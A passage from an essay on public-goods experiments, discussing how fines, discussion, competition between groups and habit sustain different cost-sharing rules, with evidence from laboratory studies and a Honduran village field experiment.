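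In Game A, this kind of competition would favour full giving, whereas Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado's criterion of least patience favours giving equal amounts. In Game B, it would spread the habit of reaching the target but could not favour one way of sharing the cost over another, because every split that reaches the target creates the same surplus.

### The hold of history

Habit can keep a sharing rule in place without fines or rival groups, as the customary crop shares in Illinois show, but it can also preserve a bad arrangement. Ramalingam and Stoddard (2020), in *Old habits die hard*, studied linear games in groups of two rich and two poor members. After a period of unequal incomes, they either moved money from the rich to the poor to make incomes equal, or gave the poor extra money without taking any from the rich.

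They expected both measures to raise giving, based on a theory of reciprocity in which people feel obliged to match the smallest gift among any set of members large enough to benefit from giving to each other. Poor members can't give more than they have, which limits what the rich owe. In Game A the rich player would owe at most 25, as under the equal-amounts rule. If both players had 50, each could owe as much as 50.

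Equalising incomes didn't raise giving, which stayed below the level in groups that had been equal from the start. Giving the poor extra money was barely more effective. Members who had been rich kept holding back, and those who had been poor began to do the same. Ramalingam and Stoddard also cite two experiments with another type of public good, in which equalising incomes made no difference after mild inequality and reduced giving after severe inequality.

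This result is hard to reconcile with the argument about the richest member, since equal incomes should remove much of that member's temptation. It is easier to explain if people learn what to expect from each other and then stop reassessing. But an hour in a laboratory is a short time, and villagers whose incomes have become more equal over decades might adjust.

In a field experiment in Honduras, reported in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people from 134 villages played a giving game for ten rounds in anonymous groups of five. Each could give up to 12 lempiras a round, about a quarter of what a rural person there earns in a day. Participants soon separated into high and low givers, and few switched later. Drops from high to low giving were more common than rises from low to high. When about 60% of players gave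 more than average in the first few rounds, giving was very likely to stay high.

Participants gave almost one lempira more in a round if the rest of their group had given one more in the round before. People with more friends in the village gave more and were less likely to drop to the low path, although they didn't know who was in their group.

All the participants had the same amount to give, so equal amounts were also equal shares, and the experiment can't show which rule would last among people with unequal incomes. Such people would probably still respond to each other in the same way. When people match the last round's giving almost one for one, a chance rise or fall in giving tends to last. In an unequal group, rich and poor would drift towards equal amounts if they matched amounts, and towards equal shares if they matched shares. Buckley and Croson's participants, who saw only the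 average amount given, ended up close to equal amounts.

Papamichalis and colleagues also found that household wealth did not reliably predict how much people gave. Richer villagers apparently felt no duty to give more of the money the experimenters had handed to everyone, though they might feel differently about their own money.

### Mistakes, newcomers and lost income

The supports push groups towards different rules:

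| Support | Rule it favours |
|---|---|
| Fines | Equal shares when luck decides incomes, with more tolerance for the rich when they have earned them, and equal amounts when everyone faces the same cap |
| Talk and rewards | Larger gifts from those who benefit more, often so that everyone earns the same |
| Compulsory minimum | Progressive giving, if the minimum itself is progressive |
| Competition between groups | Whatever creates the largest surplus, with no preference among the successful splits in Game B |
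| Habit | Whatever the group did first |

Fines deal with mistakes much better than the grim strategy. A member who gives too little by accident pays a fine, and the others can go on giving. But members have to agree on what counts as a mistake. In the unequal-benefit groups, a favoured member who gave the same as everybody else kept one rule and broke another. Reuben and Riedl cite earlier research in which people in such groups were more likely to retaliate after a fine. A compulsory minimum limits how far giving can fall after a mistake, and talking lets people sort out what happened. In Lyon, giving in unequal groups rose in each round that began with a discussion. Habit offers the least protection, because the others copy the mistake.

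None of these experiments let new members join a group, so there is little evidence about newcomers. In the simulations by Bowles and colleagues, newcomers follow the local sharing custom because that is their best choice when almost everyone else does. This assumption is more convincing where neighbours punish people who don't share. The Honduran results hint at how many newcomers a group could take in without such pressure. If the 60% threshold applied to a single group of five, a group of generous givers could replace two members with people who give little and probably stay on the high path, but not three.

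Changes in income do the most damage to rules that nobody can check. The participants in Amsterdam could see what everyone earned. In a village where people can't, neighbours may mistake a household that gives less after a bad harvest for a cheat and fine it, even though it kept to the proportional rule. Equal amounts are easy to check, but they fail in Game B once the poor player loses any income, and so would a compulsory minimum of 12. Habits adjust least to changes in income. If Ramalingam and Stoddard's result holds outside the laboratory, a few bad years that make a village less equal could lower giving long after incomes have recovered.
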